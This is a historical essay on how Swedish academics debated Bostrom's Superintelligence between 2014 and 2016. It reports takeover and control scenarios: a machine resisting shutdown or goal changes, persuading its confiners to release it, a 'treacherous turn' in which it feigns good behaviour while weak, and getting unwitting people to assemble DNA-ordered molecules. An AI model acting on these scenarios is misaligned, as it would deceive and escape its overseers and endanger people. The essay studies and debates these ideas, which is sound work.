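# Sweden's debate over Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014 to 2016

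## Bostrom's argument and the people who debated it in Sweden

Oxford University Press published the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. Bostrom argued that people may one day build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and that such a machine could destroy humanity even if no one wanted it to. The book became a bestseller. In Sweden, where Bostrom grew up, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers debated it for about two years in newspapers, a philosophy journal and a blog. Some thought the danger was pressing, while others doubted that the subject belonged to science at all.

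Bostrom was born Niklas Boström in Helsingborg in 1973. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on his career, Ough (2025) writes that in 1989 the teenage Bostrom took a library book of German philosophy into a forest clearing and decided to devote his life to study. He left school, worked quickly through the syllabuses at home, and took a degree at the University of Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with a small part of a large gift from the entrepreneur James Martin, and he directed it until it closed in April 2024.

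Much of the institute's work concerned existential risks, meaning risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value even a fairly small reduction in such risk has enormous expected value, because the whole future is at stake. By Ough's account, *Superintelligence* began as the chapter on artificial intelligence in a planned book about catastrophes of all kinds, and grew into a book of its own.

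### The argument of the book

In *Superintelligens*, the Swedish edition published by Fri Tanke, Bostrom starts with machines that match people in general intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They would have common sense and could learn, reason and plan across a wide range of fields. Bostrom writes that forecasters since the 1940s have tended to put AGI about twenty years away, and that the predicted date has moved back by a year every year. He adds that twenty years may also be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage a bold prediction can do to their reputation.

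Bostrom wrote that the technical difficulties had been greater than the pioneers foresaw. Many early programs worked by exhaustive search. With one rule of inference and five axioms, a program can find a five-line proof by trying all 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. A fifty-line proof would require searching 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, combinations, which no computer can do. But we can infer little from past disappointment about how much difficulty remains, and Bostrom did not use it to predict a date.

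Bostrom's argument applied to more than one technology. Engineers might program or train a machine, or they might copy the structure of a brain into a computer and run it there, which he called whole brain emulation. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a copy would have a mind. Functionalists hold that a mind consists in what a system does, so a computer running the right program would have one. The danger Bostrom described depends on what the machine can do, so it would remain even if functionalism were false.

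The next step is the intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because each system is better than the last at building its successor. Bostrom took the idea from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at all such activities would also be better at designing machines. Bostrom therefore expected that machines would not stay at the human level for long.

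How fast this goes depends, in the book, on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first human engineers supply the effort, but past some point the machine supplies most of it. If the effort is then proportional to the machine's intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. The pace of growth therefore depends heavily on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which nobody had measured. Bostrom judged that the rise to superintelligence, if it came, would probably be explosive, and that the first project to complete it might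 gain a decisive lead, in which case the goals of a single machine could determine the future.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a machine whose task is to raise the output of a paperclip factory. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could know everything about why people find paperclips unimportant and still have no reason of its own to stop making them.

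The thesis shows only that intelligence alone would not make a machine safe. Bostrom's case that it would be dangerous rests on instrumental convergence, his claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, which a system pursues only as means. The paperclip machine has reason to improve itself, since a smarter machine will find ways to make more paperclips. It also has reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it another goal, since either would mean fewer paperclips. And it can use more raw material than the factory contains. Bostrom's story ends with the machine turning first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. The machine does not hate people, but they are in its way and are made of matter it can use.

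Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had made much of this argument before Bostrom in a paper called *The basic AI drives*. In Sweden, Häggström (2018) named the paper, in *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, as one of two cornerstones of his own account of the goals a superintelligent machine would have.

Bostrom argued that even a machine told to make a million paperclips and then stop might keep going. Because it would reason by probabilities, it would never be quite certain that it had reached a million, so it could always find a use for counting again and for more equipment to count with. People can write a better instruction, but they would struggle to know in advance that they had closed every such gap when the system looking for gaps is much cleverer than they are.

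The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence acts in ways that are good for people. Bostrom sorted the proposed solutions into two groups. One limits what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and the other shapes its goals. He saw weaknesses in both. A confined machine still has to communicate with someone to be useful, and it might persuade that person to let it out. Testing is of limited help, because a machine whose goals depend on getting out has good reason to behave well while it is weak. Bostrom concluded that people need a solution before they build the machine, because they may not get a second attempt.

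He did not present any of this as established. In the preface he wrote that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and that he had likely missed considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions. He added that he thought the alternatives were worse, including the common view that we can safely ignore the matter for now. He made no testable prediction in the book, which his Swedish critics would later object to.

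### The Swedish participants

Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, became the book's chief advocate in Sweden. He was already a public figure. Cast IT's recorded interview *Technology and the Future of Humanity* introduces him as a prolific debater on science and pseudoscience and a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. David Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, thought talk of an intelligence explosion was nonsense and said so on Häggström's blog, at Häggström's invitation. Thore Husfeldt, a computer scientist at Lund University, questioned whether anyone could find a superintelligence among all possible programs. The philosopher Lars Bergström reviewed Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons* in 2016 in *Filosofisk tidskrift*, Sweden's philosophy journal for a broad readership, which he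 edited.

### Häggström's reading in 2013

Häggström was writing about the subject more than a year before *Superintelligence* came out. The earliest post in his own dated list (Häggström, 2014) is from 31 March 2013 and deals with the economics of the Singularity, as Swedish writers often called the intelligence explosion. A week later he wrote about Bostrom and the importance of avoiding human extinction. Bostrom's paper on existential risk had come out eleven days earlier.

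On 6 May he recommended Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had known Bostrom since the 1990s through an online group of people enthusiastic about using technology to improve the human body and mind. MIRI (2013) had just released Yudkowsky's 93-page report on how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

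In July 2013 Häggström discussed a survey by the computer scientists Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. The proposals included letting the machines kill us, putting the question off, regulating research, banning work on AGI altogether, and giving the machine motives that would make a good outcome more likely. Häggström did not choose among them, but he endorsed the survey's point that AGI being hard to predict does not mean it is far away. He thought it reckless to leave the subject out of humanity's five or so most important questions about the future.

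In October, Häggström (2013) published his longest treatment of the subject, *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, a review of a free 730-page e-book built around a blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. Hanson expected people to learn to copy human brains into software, which would quickly upend the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was reasonably likely if civilisation lasted long enough, and that it might take only weeks or even hours.

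Hanson and Yudkowsky also reasoned differently. Hanson extrapolated from past trends. He found that the world economy had grown at a mostly constant exponential rate, except at three jumps (the modern human brain, farming and industry), and he tried to predict a fourth from their size and timing. Häggström, speaking as a statistician, found this unconvincing because there were too few data and too little evidence of a mechanism that would make the pattern hold. Yudkowsky started from mechanisms and deduced what they would do in combination. Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky on the whole, but wrote that he didn't know which man was right and that both might be badly wrong.

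In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, illustrated the idea of an intelligence explosion with a simple calculation. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers run on computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed is infinite. Häggström had often used this calculation to explain the idea to newcomers, but by October 2013 he thought that might have been a mistake. An intelligent listener easily sees the flaw in extending a hardware trend for ever, and then concludes that the whole idea is wrong. Yudkowsky had by then dropped the argument and thought better software was the more likely cause of an intelligence explosion.

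Häggström also thought that one of Hanson's objections might still hold. Word processors make researchers a little more productive, and researchers can then design better word processors, yet this loop has not exploded. The natural explanation is that writing takes up perhaps 2 per cent of research, while thinking inside a machine's brain might account for 90 per cent. A perfect tool for writing would speed up research by about 2 per cent, and a perfect tool for thinking would speed it up tenfold. But the gain could not exceed tenfold, because the remaining 10 per cent of the work would be no faster. Häggström asked whether the machine's loop would not fizzle out in the same way, with outside logistics as the bottleneck. He suggested that a smarter machine might improve the logistics too, but he could not see why the same reply would not apply to the word processor. This is the question of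 recalcitrance in Bostrom's ratio, which Häggström had raised but not resolved nine months before he could read the book.

An anonymous reader commented that so much doomsday gloom must be making Häggström's life a misery. Häggström replied that it was not, and that beliefs should follow the evidence whether or not they make us feel good. Sumpter's guest post appeared a week after the review.

### The academy meeting of March 2014

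The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences took up the subject on 17 March 2014, at a meeting in Stockholm called "Emerging technologies and the future of humanity". The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), a notice of the event, lists seven lecturers, and Bostrom was not one of them. Three came from institutions abroad: Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in New York, Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and Anders Sandberg, a Swede who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. The other four held posts in Sweden: Karim Jebari of the Royal Institute of Technology, the physicist Ulf Danielsson and the theologian Katarina Westerlund from Uppsala, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius from Stockholm.

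The academy hosted the meeting, and the notice lists no individual organiser, but Häggström very probably had a large part in organising it. The meeting's stated purpose was to avoid running "blindfolded at full speed" into dangerous territory, and he used the same image in an essay title two years later. He also wrote the editorial, *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), for the papers from the meeting in *Physica Scripta*, the academy's physics journal. When he announced the collection in January 2015, it held three papers besides his editorial.

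One of the three, Baum's *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies* (2014), shows how such a meeting leads to the question of bans. Baum considered technologies that promise great benefits but carry some risk of destroying civilisation. His first precedent was the first nuclear test. Some physicists had suspected that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they understood the physics well enough to work out, correctly, that it would not. Baum counted AGI as a dilemma still in the making, since it could solve many human problems or kill everyone, depending on its design. In each case, one of the two options is to forgo the technology, and anyone who takes that option seriously has to ask who would do so and whether the rest would have to be stopped.

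Five days after the meeting, Häggström published a blog post titled "Bans on research - an unseemly topic to discuss at a science academy?" The title suggests that someone at the academy had found the topic out of place. The most likely reason is an assumption that Häggström (2016) later described in *Let us not run blindfolded into the minefield of future technologies*, though without mentioning the meeting. He wrote that most people assume scientific and technical progress is our salvation, and the more of it the better. He found this assumption among researchers, university administrators, research funding agencies and government ministries. An academy of sciences exists to promote research, so even a hypothetical discussion of banning some of it conflicts with that purpose.

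## Swedish press coverage and Häggström's review

### A column in Dagens Nyheter

On 22 June 2014, shortly before *Superintelligence* came out, Maria Gunther Axelsson, the science editor of the national daily Dagens Nyheter, devoted a column to the Singularity. On his blog that month, Häggström called it a small step towards waking the public, but regretted that it was behind a paywall. He complained that the mainstream media and the public debate otherwise offered almost nothing on the subject. Two earlier books, by the economist James Miller and the documentary film-maker James Barrat, had changed this only marginally, and he wondered whether Bostrom's would do any better.

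A similar warning had appeared on 1 May in the British newspaper The Independent, where the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be our worst mistake ever. Häggström (2014) guessed that the initiative had come from co-author Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist, because the article closely resembled one of Tegmark's earlier texts. A commenter on the blog noted that the Swedish business daily Dagens Industri had also reported Hawking's warning.

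Gunther Axelsson's column quoted Häggström's line, borrowed from Yudkowsky, that a machine may have some other use for the atoms you are made of. The blogger Per Kraulis objected in a post whose title means "The computer's existential anguish: why Stephen Hawking is wrong". He asked who decides on this other use, since a machine pursues whatever goals its designer gave it and he knew of no machine that could form its own. He argued that people assume an intelligent machine would want to stay alive, multiply and take over because they want these things themselves. In his view, people want them because 3.6 billion years of evolution removed every line of organisms that lost the urge or the ability to reproduce, whereas nobody has bred computers by copying the ones that resisted being switched off.

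Häggström replied on 24 June that some developers do breed programs, using evolutionary algorithms that produce random variants, keep the best and repeat. He wrote that a drive to survive might arise there as it did in nature. This reply is fairly weak, because the programmers decide what counts as "best", and resisting the off switch helps a program only if it happens to raise its score. He added that a terrorist, a dictator or a bored teenage hacker might build in such drives on purpose. He described both points as intellectual warm-up.

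Häggström relied on Omohundro's argument that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. This argument would hold even if Kraulis were entirely right about evolution, because it requires only that the machine have a task, not an urge to live. Kraulis was also right that designers set the goal, but Häggström was worried about goals that designers had chosen and thought harmless.

Kraulis had also written that biological thinking was entirely absent from the discussion. In response, Häggström named two works on the Singularity in which evolution is prominent, one of them by Bostrom and Carl Shulman. He claimed only that Kraulis's argument had holes, and said he did not know what would happen. Kraulis had replied by 8 July.

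### The review in Axess

Häggström also wrote about the subject for two magazines that year. The popular science magazine Forskning och Framsteg published his article *Vad händer när datorerna blir smartare än vi?* (2014) ("What happens when computers become smarter than us?") in issue 7. Axess, a magazine of culture and public affairs, published his review of *Superintelligence* in issue 6. Its editors gave the review the headline "En ren kontrollfråga" ("Purely a matter of control"), which he took to be an attempt at a rather pointless pun. On 10 September he posted his own English translation of the review as *Superintelligence review* (2014).

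He began with an earlier issue of the same magazine, Axess 3/2014, in which eight writers had discussed what robots would do to work, starting from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Häggström took their question seriously. Workers had always found new tasks about as fast as machines took over the old ones, but machines were now moving into intellectual work, and it was unclear whether society could get through the change without terrible social consequences. He then wrote that far more than a turbulent labour market was at stake.

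Häggström acknowledged that the field had made embarrassing predictions and that nobody had yet built AGI. But computers had beaten the best humans at chess and at the quiz game Jeopardy, and Google's cars were driving themselves through city traffic. He thought people underestimated such progress because, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy had said, no one calls something AI any more once it works.

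He refused to put a date on the breakthrough, writing that it was hard to say even whether 2030 or 2200 was the more realistic prediction. So wide a range is hard to prove wrong, but anyone who cannot rule out 2030 has reason to start work on the control problem at once, because solving it might take decades.

On the control problem, Häggström stressed, as Bostrom had, that people must get the machine's goals right in detail beforehand. For example, a machine whose final goal is to make us happy might rewire our brains so that we are happy whatever happens to us. Häggström reported that only a tiny fraction of the many thousands of people working on AI took a serious interest in the problem, and that Bostrom hoped to recruit some of the next generation's best mathematicians to work on it.

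The English version uses the word "drives" for both final and instrumental goals. A reader pointed out that Bostrom deliberately avoids the word because it suggests that the machine feels something. The exchange with Kraulis had already shown the problem with the word, which is that an urge seems to need an origin like evolution, whereas a goal may come from a line in a program.

Häggström ended by writing that if the book got the reception it deserved, it might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, "or ever". Carson's 1962 book warned that pesticides were harming wildlife and helped start the modern environmental movement. The comparison fits the effect Häggström hoped Bostrom's book would have better than it fits the evidence, since Carson could point to dead birds and Bostrom was writing about a machine that did not exist.

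Häggström raised no objections of his own to Bostrom's argument in the review. In a footnote on the blog, he recommended two other responses to the book, by Tegmark and Hanson. Tegmark thought the control problem might be even harder than Bostrom suggested, while Hanson still doubted that machines would surpass the human level as quickly as Bostrom expected. Häggström thought Hanson's argument deserved serious attention, and he developed some doubts of his own in the posts that followed.

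### The computer without a body

The blog readers were less respectful. One of them asked how a computer could be a threat if it could not move, act or perceive its surroundings. He described it as a tin box full of silicon that takes in data and puts out only a file. Before the universe could fill up with paperclips, he argued, a mine would have to deliver iron, a steelworks would have to draw wire and somebody would have to build the factory. For that the machine would need something like the humanoid robots in the Swedish television series *Äkta människor* ("Real Humans"), and an energy technology that might be centuries away. Until then, people could trick the machine's sensors into registering that wire was going in and paperclips were coming out. He did worry about military AI, since drones could already move and act.

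Häggström replied that a superintelligence would need neither humanoid robots nor new energy technology to take over the world. He thought the sensor trick looked suspiciously like the naive argument that we can always pull the plug, and that the reader was too quick to decide what a superintelligence could not do. He referred him to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which the machine emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules for paying customers, then gets an unwitting person to mix what arrives in the post. This answers the reader's original objection, because a machine that can send messages can get people to do physical work for it. It does not show whether any DNA sequence could do what Yudkowsky imagined.

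Häggström also advised the reader to read Bostrom's book before deciding he understood the matter. The reader answered that he had read half of it, and that the objection had occurred to him while reading. After another commenter sent him a link about attempts to confine an AI, he granted that denying a machine the means to act was a challenge, and that a machine spread across global networks would be no easier to confine. Trading programs were already moving prices on the stock exchanges.

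Another reader asked whether all superintelligent machines would agree with one another and whether it might be wise to build many different ones from the start. Häggström answered "probably not" to the first question and said the second idea sounded horribly dangerous.

### Whether human values can be programmed

Häggström had far more to say about the book than fit in the review, and he published five further posts between 12 and 18 September. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, Häggström (2014) asked what happens if human values contradict one another too deeply for anyone to untangle.

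A machine told to make us smile might paralyse our faces into permanent grins. To avoid spelling out our values, Bostrom leaned towards Yudkowsky's indirect method, coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that agreed, so the method can only work if some of them do.

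Häggström feared that a series of futures, each better than the last, might quickly lead to one that nearly everyone rejects. In that future, everyone lies in bed on life support, cut off from everyone else, while electrodes give their brains the greatest pleasure those brains can feel. He thought nearly everyone rejects it because it leaves nothing to strive for. But if people in a future F1 have something to strive for, they must be missing something. A future F2 that is the same except that people have the missing thing must be better, or the thing would not have been worth striving for. If F2 still leaves something to strive for, the same reasoning leads to a better F3, and so on.

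In that case our preferences are circular. Each future in the series is better than the one before it, but the last is worse than the first. A machine that maximises human values has to score each future, and scores that rise at every step can't end lower than they began.

To resolve the contradiction, a reader suggested that what is good for us may be a whole sequence: choosing a goal, meeting unexpected trouble, getting through it, reaching the goal and looking back on how we grew. If so, F2 need not be better than F1, because giving people the missing thing takes away part of what was valuable. This seems a good answer to the example, but the reader recognized that a more complicated theory of the good is harder to program without a perverse result. Häggström did not know how serious his example was, but he thought there might be other contradictions that could not be resolved. These would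 be a problem for any plan for humanity's long-term future, with or without a superintelligence.

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, discussed the idea of letting a superintelligent machine discover what is objectively right and then do it. If the right thing is to maximise pleasure, the machine might convert all matter within reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and we would die. Bostrom proposed keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and giving up the other hundred billion galaxies, which he thought was consistent with placing great weight on morality. Häggström disagreed, because the outcome for the other galaxies is the same either way. The choice therefore concerns only the Milky Way, where Bostrom might be preferring 10²⁴ happy beings to 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström admitted that he shared this preference.

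In a footnote to the same post, he raised his most direct doubt about the book. He suggested that some unknown principle might make every sufficiently intelligent being discover objective morality and act on it, which would make the orthogonality thesis false. He guessed that no such principle existed, but pointed out that nobody had proved the thesis.

### Faster or slower

Häggström thought that slower progress towards AGI would be safer in most cases. But he and his friend Claes Strannegård, an AI researcher in Gothenburg, had co-written two papers aimed at eventually creating AGI. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014), he asked himself whether he was worsening humanity's chances of survival for the sake of his career.

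His defence was that the speed of AGI research matters less than its ratio to the speed of work on the control problem. Arithmetic supports him. If AGI requires an amount of work *A*, done at a steady rate *a*, and the control problem requires *C*, done at a steady rate *c*, then the control problem is solved first if *C*/*c* < *A*/*a*, or equivalently *c*/*a* > *C*/*A*, so only the ratio of the rates matters. Häggström conceded that the two papers contained no work on the control problem, but he hoped that his presence would raise the share of AI researchers who cared about it.

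In *Superintelligence odds and ends IV* (2014), a post mostly about Bostrom's dry humour, Häggström estimated that barely ten researchers, if that, were working seriously on the control problem. One convert might therefore increase that effort by something like a tenth, while one more AGI researcher among thousands would add almost nothing to AGI research. The argument is weakest in assuming that taking part in AI research makes converts. Strannegård told the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU-journalen, in 2013 that he had become more worried about some future scenarios after a conference in Oxford. Häggström had also been there, but he credited a talk by Omohundro.

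Häggström also considered a defence of starting research on a dangerous technology immediately. Bostrom had taken it from Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. The argument is that society will prepare for the technology only when it takes the prospect seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins early has poorer tools and takes longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. But the argument leaves out the preparation already under way. The few people already working on safety would lose time if the early start also brought the technology sooner.

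Häggström himself worried that someone who reasons like this soon starts choosing public statements for their effect. If everyone did so, nobody could tell any longer what anyone believed, which he called a nightmare scenario. Bostrom expressed similar qualms in the book. One reader asked whether that scenario had already come about.

The last of the five posts, on 18 September, bore the title "What is an important research accomplishment?"

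### From 2015 to the Swedish edition

Häggström mentions few newspaper pieces about the book on his blog, which is the fullest running record of the Swedish discussion. But he mainly tracked his own writing, and Svenska Dagbladet, Sydsvenskan, Helsingborgs Dagblad or Sveriges Radio may well have carried reviews or interviews that he did not list.

In January 2015 Häggström, Bostrom, Hawking and more than a thousand others signed an open letter asking researchers to give higher priority to making AI safe and beneficial. In June Häggström wrote about an objection that troubled him more than Kraulis's had. It came from the philosopher John Danaher and concerned Bostrom's warning of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak machine behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Danaher compared this to a religious answer to the problem of evil, which holds that God has reasons for allowing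 suffering that we are too limited to grasp. Both ideas imply that appearances are worthless as evidence of what a superior mind intends. Someone who accepts the religious answer cannot know whether to rescue an injured child, because the child's suffering may serve some greater good.

Häggström's first reaction was that the comparison was unfair, since the believer is in this position now and Bostrom was describing a possible future. Danaher's answer was that if a machine can hide its intelligence, Google's self-driving car might already be doing so. Häggström wrote that he did not know what to make of this. Part of the answer may be that engineers in 2015 had reasons besides the car's good behaviour to think it could not plan a deception. They would have fewer such reasons with a more general machine, so Danaher's worry remains in that case.

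That autumn the debate moved to Filosofisk tidskrift, where Husfeldt (2015) discussed whether anyone could find a superintelligence, in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek*. In December Häggström (2015) discussed an anthology of 186 short pieces on AI, in *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think*. He sided with Yudkowsky and Tegmark, but was disappointed that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom he greatly admired, had compared the Singularity to an urban legend and then changed the subject without giving an argument. Bergström (2016) and a blogger at Debunking Denialism, in *Harbingers of Doom Part III* (2016), were among those who reviewed Häggström's own book.

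Swedes debated Bostrom's book from 2014 to 2016 without a Swedish translation, and those who did not read English had to rely on summaries such as the one in Axess. Fri Tanke published the first Swedish edition, a 516-page translation by Jim Jakobsson, in 2017, and Filosofisk tidskrift reviewed it in 2019.

The publisher Christer Sturmark brought Bostrom and Dennett to Stockholm in November 2017 to market the translations of *Superintelligence* and Dennett's latest book, at a seminar on consciousness and thinking machines. In *Do not obey in advance*, Häggström (2017) recalled going there hoping someone would finally press Dennett for his reasons. About 800 people came, which he called a fantastic figure for a philosophy seminar.

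## Whether a superintelligence can be predicted or found

By then, two academics in Sweden had given Häggström the kind of reasons he wanted from Dennett. David Sumpter argued in 2013 that nobody had the data to say anything useful about an intelligence explosion. Thore Husfeldt argued in 2015 that we may never find a superintelligent program, even if one is possible.

### Sumpter's chariot

In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, a post on Häggström's blog, Sumpter (2013) said he had not reviewed the whole literature. He had read a short book by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, and browsed a few of Bostrom's articles. He enjoyed them and saw nothing logically wrong with them. He used "nonsense" to mean a model of the future that the available observations do not make reliable.

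Sumpter asked the reader to imagine living in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and seeing a wheeled chariot for the first time. You might foresee engines replacing the horses, tracks covering the planet, flying chariots that drop bombs, and eventually a bomb that could destroy a city. You would be broadly right, but Sumpter argued that your neighbours would still be right to call it nonsense and send you back to the harvest, because a passing chariot is hardly any evidence about bombers. He said you would have advanced science if you had thought of building a four-wheeled waggon to carry the crops.

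In Sumpter's notation, M1 is the vision of bombers, M2 is the four-wheeled waggon, and P(M1 | data) is the probability of M1 given what the observer knows. P(M2 | data) is so much larger than P(M1 | data) that the observer can dismiss M1. He compared the intelligence explosion with more modest projects, such as a person-sized robot that can walk for two minutes in a small gust of wind. He thought these more probable and said scientists were right to spend their time on them.

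Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied the next day. He read Sumpter as claiming that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely and was not a scientific topic. Against the first claim, he objected that a much harder task need not be much less likely to succeed. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon all 16 times he had started it. For the next race, he put his chance of completing the first 500 metres at 0.995 and all 21,097.5 metres at 0.97. By these estimates, he was only about 2.5 per cent less likely to complete a distance 42 times as long.

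The example shows that something can be many times harder without being many times less likely. One reader thought it needlessly weak, since running a half marathon is much like running 500 metres 42 times, and suggested rockets instead. Engineers made a trip to the moon possible by improving rockets step by step, though anyone who watched Robert Goddard struggle to make his early rockets fly straight for ten metres could have called such a trip absurdly improbable.

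In the comments, Sumpter answered that he had not meant to call the explosion unlikely. He had written in the post that he did not know whether it would happen, although a reader could easily miss this after the talk of tiny probabilities. He argued that Häggström could predict his race because data on him and many other runners support a good model of running, whereas an intelligence explosion has many plausible models. Someone might start from bioengineering, from programs that play Jeopardy, or from Moore's law, the observed exponential growth of computing hardware. Each model would have many parameters that nobody could estimate, and some would predict an explosion while others would not. The half marathon example somewhat supports this claim, because Häggström's 0.97 came from 16 earlier races.

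Häggström had a different answer to the charge that the subject was unscientific. He argued that nobody can test a forecast of the climate in 2100 today, yet it counts as science because it follows from testable things such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Similarly, as far as he knew, nobody had ever immersed a newborn baby in fuming nitric acid for half an hour, but chemistry and physiology leave no doubt about the result. He thought researchers could reason about an intelligence explosion in the same way, starting from hardware trends, human cognitive biases and the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once.

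This shows that the subject can be scientific in principle. But climate scientists have equations for calculating a temperature from the greenhouse effect, and in 2013 nobody had anything comparable for predicting an intelligence explosion from Moore's law. Häggström admitted that climate science had an incomparably firmer scientific basis.

Both men said they did not know whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and they mostly disagreed about what to do given that uncertainty. Sumpter took the view of someone who has to divide up research money. He pointed out that Darwin spent five years sailing round the world and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched a tree of life, whereas the texts Häggström recommended had much theory and little data. Häggström replied that climate research already got at least a thousand times as much money, and that it would be reasonable to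 spend a little on a question on which humanity's future might depend.

The chariot example leaves out the risk of waiting. The Mesopotamian lost nothing by going back to the harvest, since bombers were 5,000 years away and later generations had time to think about them. If Bostrom was right that people may get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, waiting for good data could be fatal. A commenter made much the same point, and Häggström agreed. This is a good reason to study the question early, but it does not make an intelligence explosion more likely.

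### Turing's library

Another reader, Emil, asked why machine intelligence should pass ours before physical limits stopped its growth. Häggström called this an open problem. Husfeldt, though a sceptic, thought the human brain was unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

Husfeldt published his essay in English on his blog in spring 2015, and *Filosofisk tidskrift* printed the Swedish version in its fourth issue that year. He began from a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges about a library that contains every possible book of a certain format. One book is *Hamlet*, a million others are *Hamlet* with exactly one misprint, and almost all the rest are gibberish. The librarians despair because the library contains everything worth reading but they cannot find it.

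Husfeldt filled his library with computer programs instead, and named it after Alan Turing. Most of the volumes do nothing useful. One prints "Hello, world!", and another contains Eliza, a program from 1966 that imitates conversation by rearranging what the user types. If functionalism is true, some volume describes Einstein's brain. Husfeldt thought it would be smug to suppose that evolution had built the best possible problem solver in just a few million generations. He concluded that another volume must describe something far more intelligent, a program he called the monster.

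He therefore granted Bostrom that a superintelligence is possible, and doubted only that anyone would come across it. People outside computer science may assume that a fast computer could simply try every program in turn. Husfeldt's arithmetic shows how badly this fails. Programs in Lisp, an early language for AI, use an alphabet of at most 128 characters, so the number of possible programs of 13 characters is

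128¹³ = 2⁹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷.

A computer running since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago, would have run for about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. At a billion steps a second, and with only one step per program, it would have checked 4.4 × 10²⁶ programs, or about 18 per cent of those with 13 characters. The program that prints "Hello, world!" has 23 characters, and the same computer would need about 9 × 10³¹ years to try every program of that length. More computers would hardly help, because each extra character multiplies the work by 128. Using a million machines would extend the length of program that could be searched in the same time by less than three characters.

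Husfeldt thought Bostrom had paid almost no attention to this. On whole brain emulation, Bostrom wrote that once people can automatically emulate small quantities of brain tissue, the problem reduces to one of scaling. Husfeldt replied that for him scaling was the whole problem.

### The path that evolution found

*The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (Häggström, 2015) replied to Husfeldt in April. Husfeldt impressed Häggström more than Sumpter had. Häggström wrote that Husfeldt had read the book carefully, attacked no straw men and committed no obvious fallacy.

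Häggström accepted the arithmetic, but said it would settle the matter only if the library had no structure, so that finding a good program did not help anyone find a better one. In that case nobody could write useful programs, yet a beginner can write a 23-character "Hello, world!" program in a few seconds. Häggström had met the same assumption in the work of William Dembski, an American advocate of intelligent design, who had used it to argue that Darwinian evolution is impossible. Unlike Dembski, who had hidden the assumption behind mathematics, Husfeldt admitted that better methods than exhaustive search might exist.

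Evolution was Husfeldt's own example of such a method. It reached the human brain by small improvements over hundreds of millions of years, so a path through the library must exist. Husfeldt called this path a gradient, and wrote that we don't know how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. He thought copying evolution in a computer would not solve the problem, because it would require simulating whole environments as well as the brains in them. Häggström was more hopeful, because he thought people could imitate evolution and also use their own intelligence to make large jumps that evolution cannot.

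Husfeldt also relied on the theory of computational complexity. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP. If they are right, no method can quickly solve every instance of the hardest problems in NP. Husfeldt wrote that after more than a generation of serious research, nobody knew anything better than exhaustive search for many of these problems.

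Häggström agreed that P is probably not equal to NP but did not see why this should be an obstacle. He argued that people do many impressive things with computers without a method that is fast on every case, and that evolution produced the brain without one. Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers who thought the worry about superintelligence was misplaced, agreed with him on this point. In *Singularities and Cognitive Computing* (2017), Dubhashi wrote that by similar reasoning self-driving cars should have been impossible, since closely related problems are provably intractable in complexity theory.

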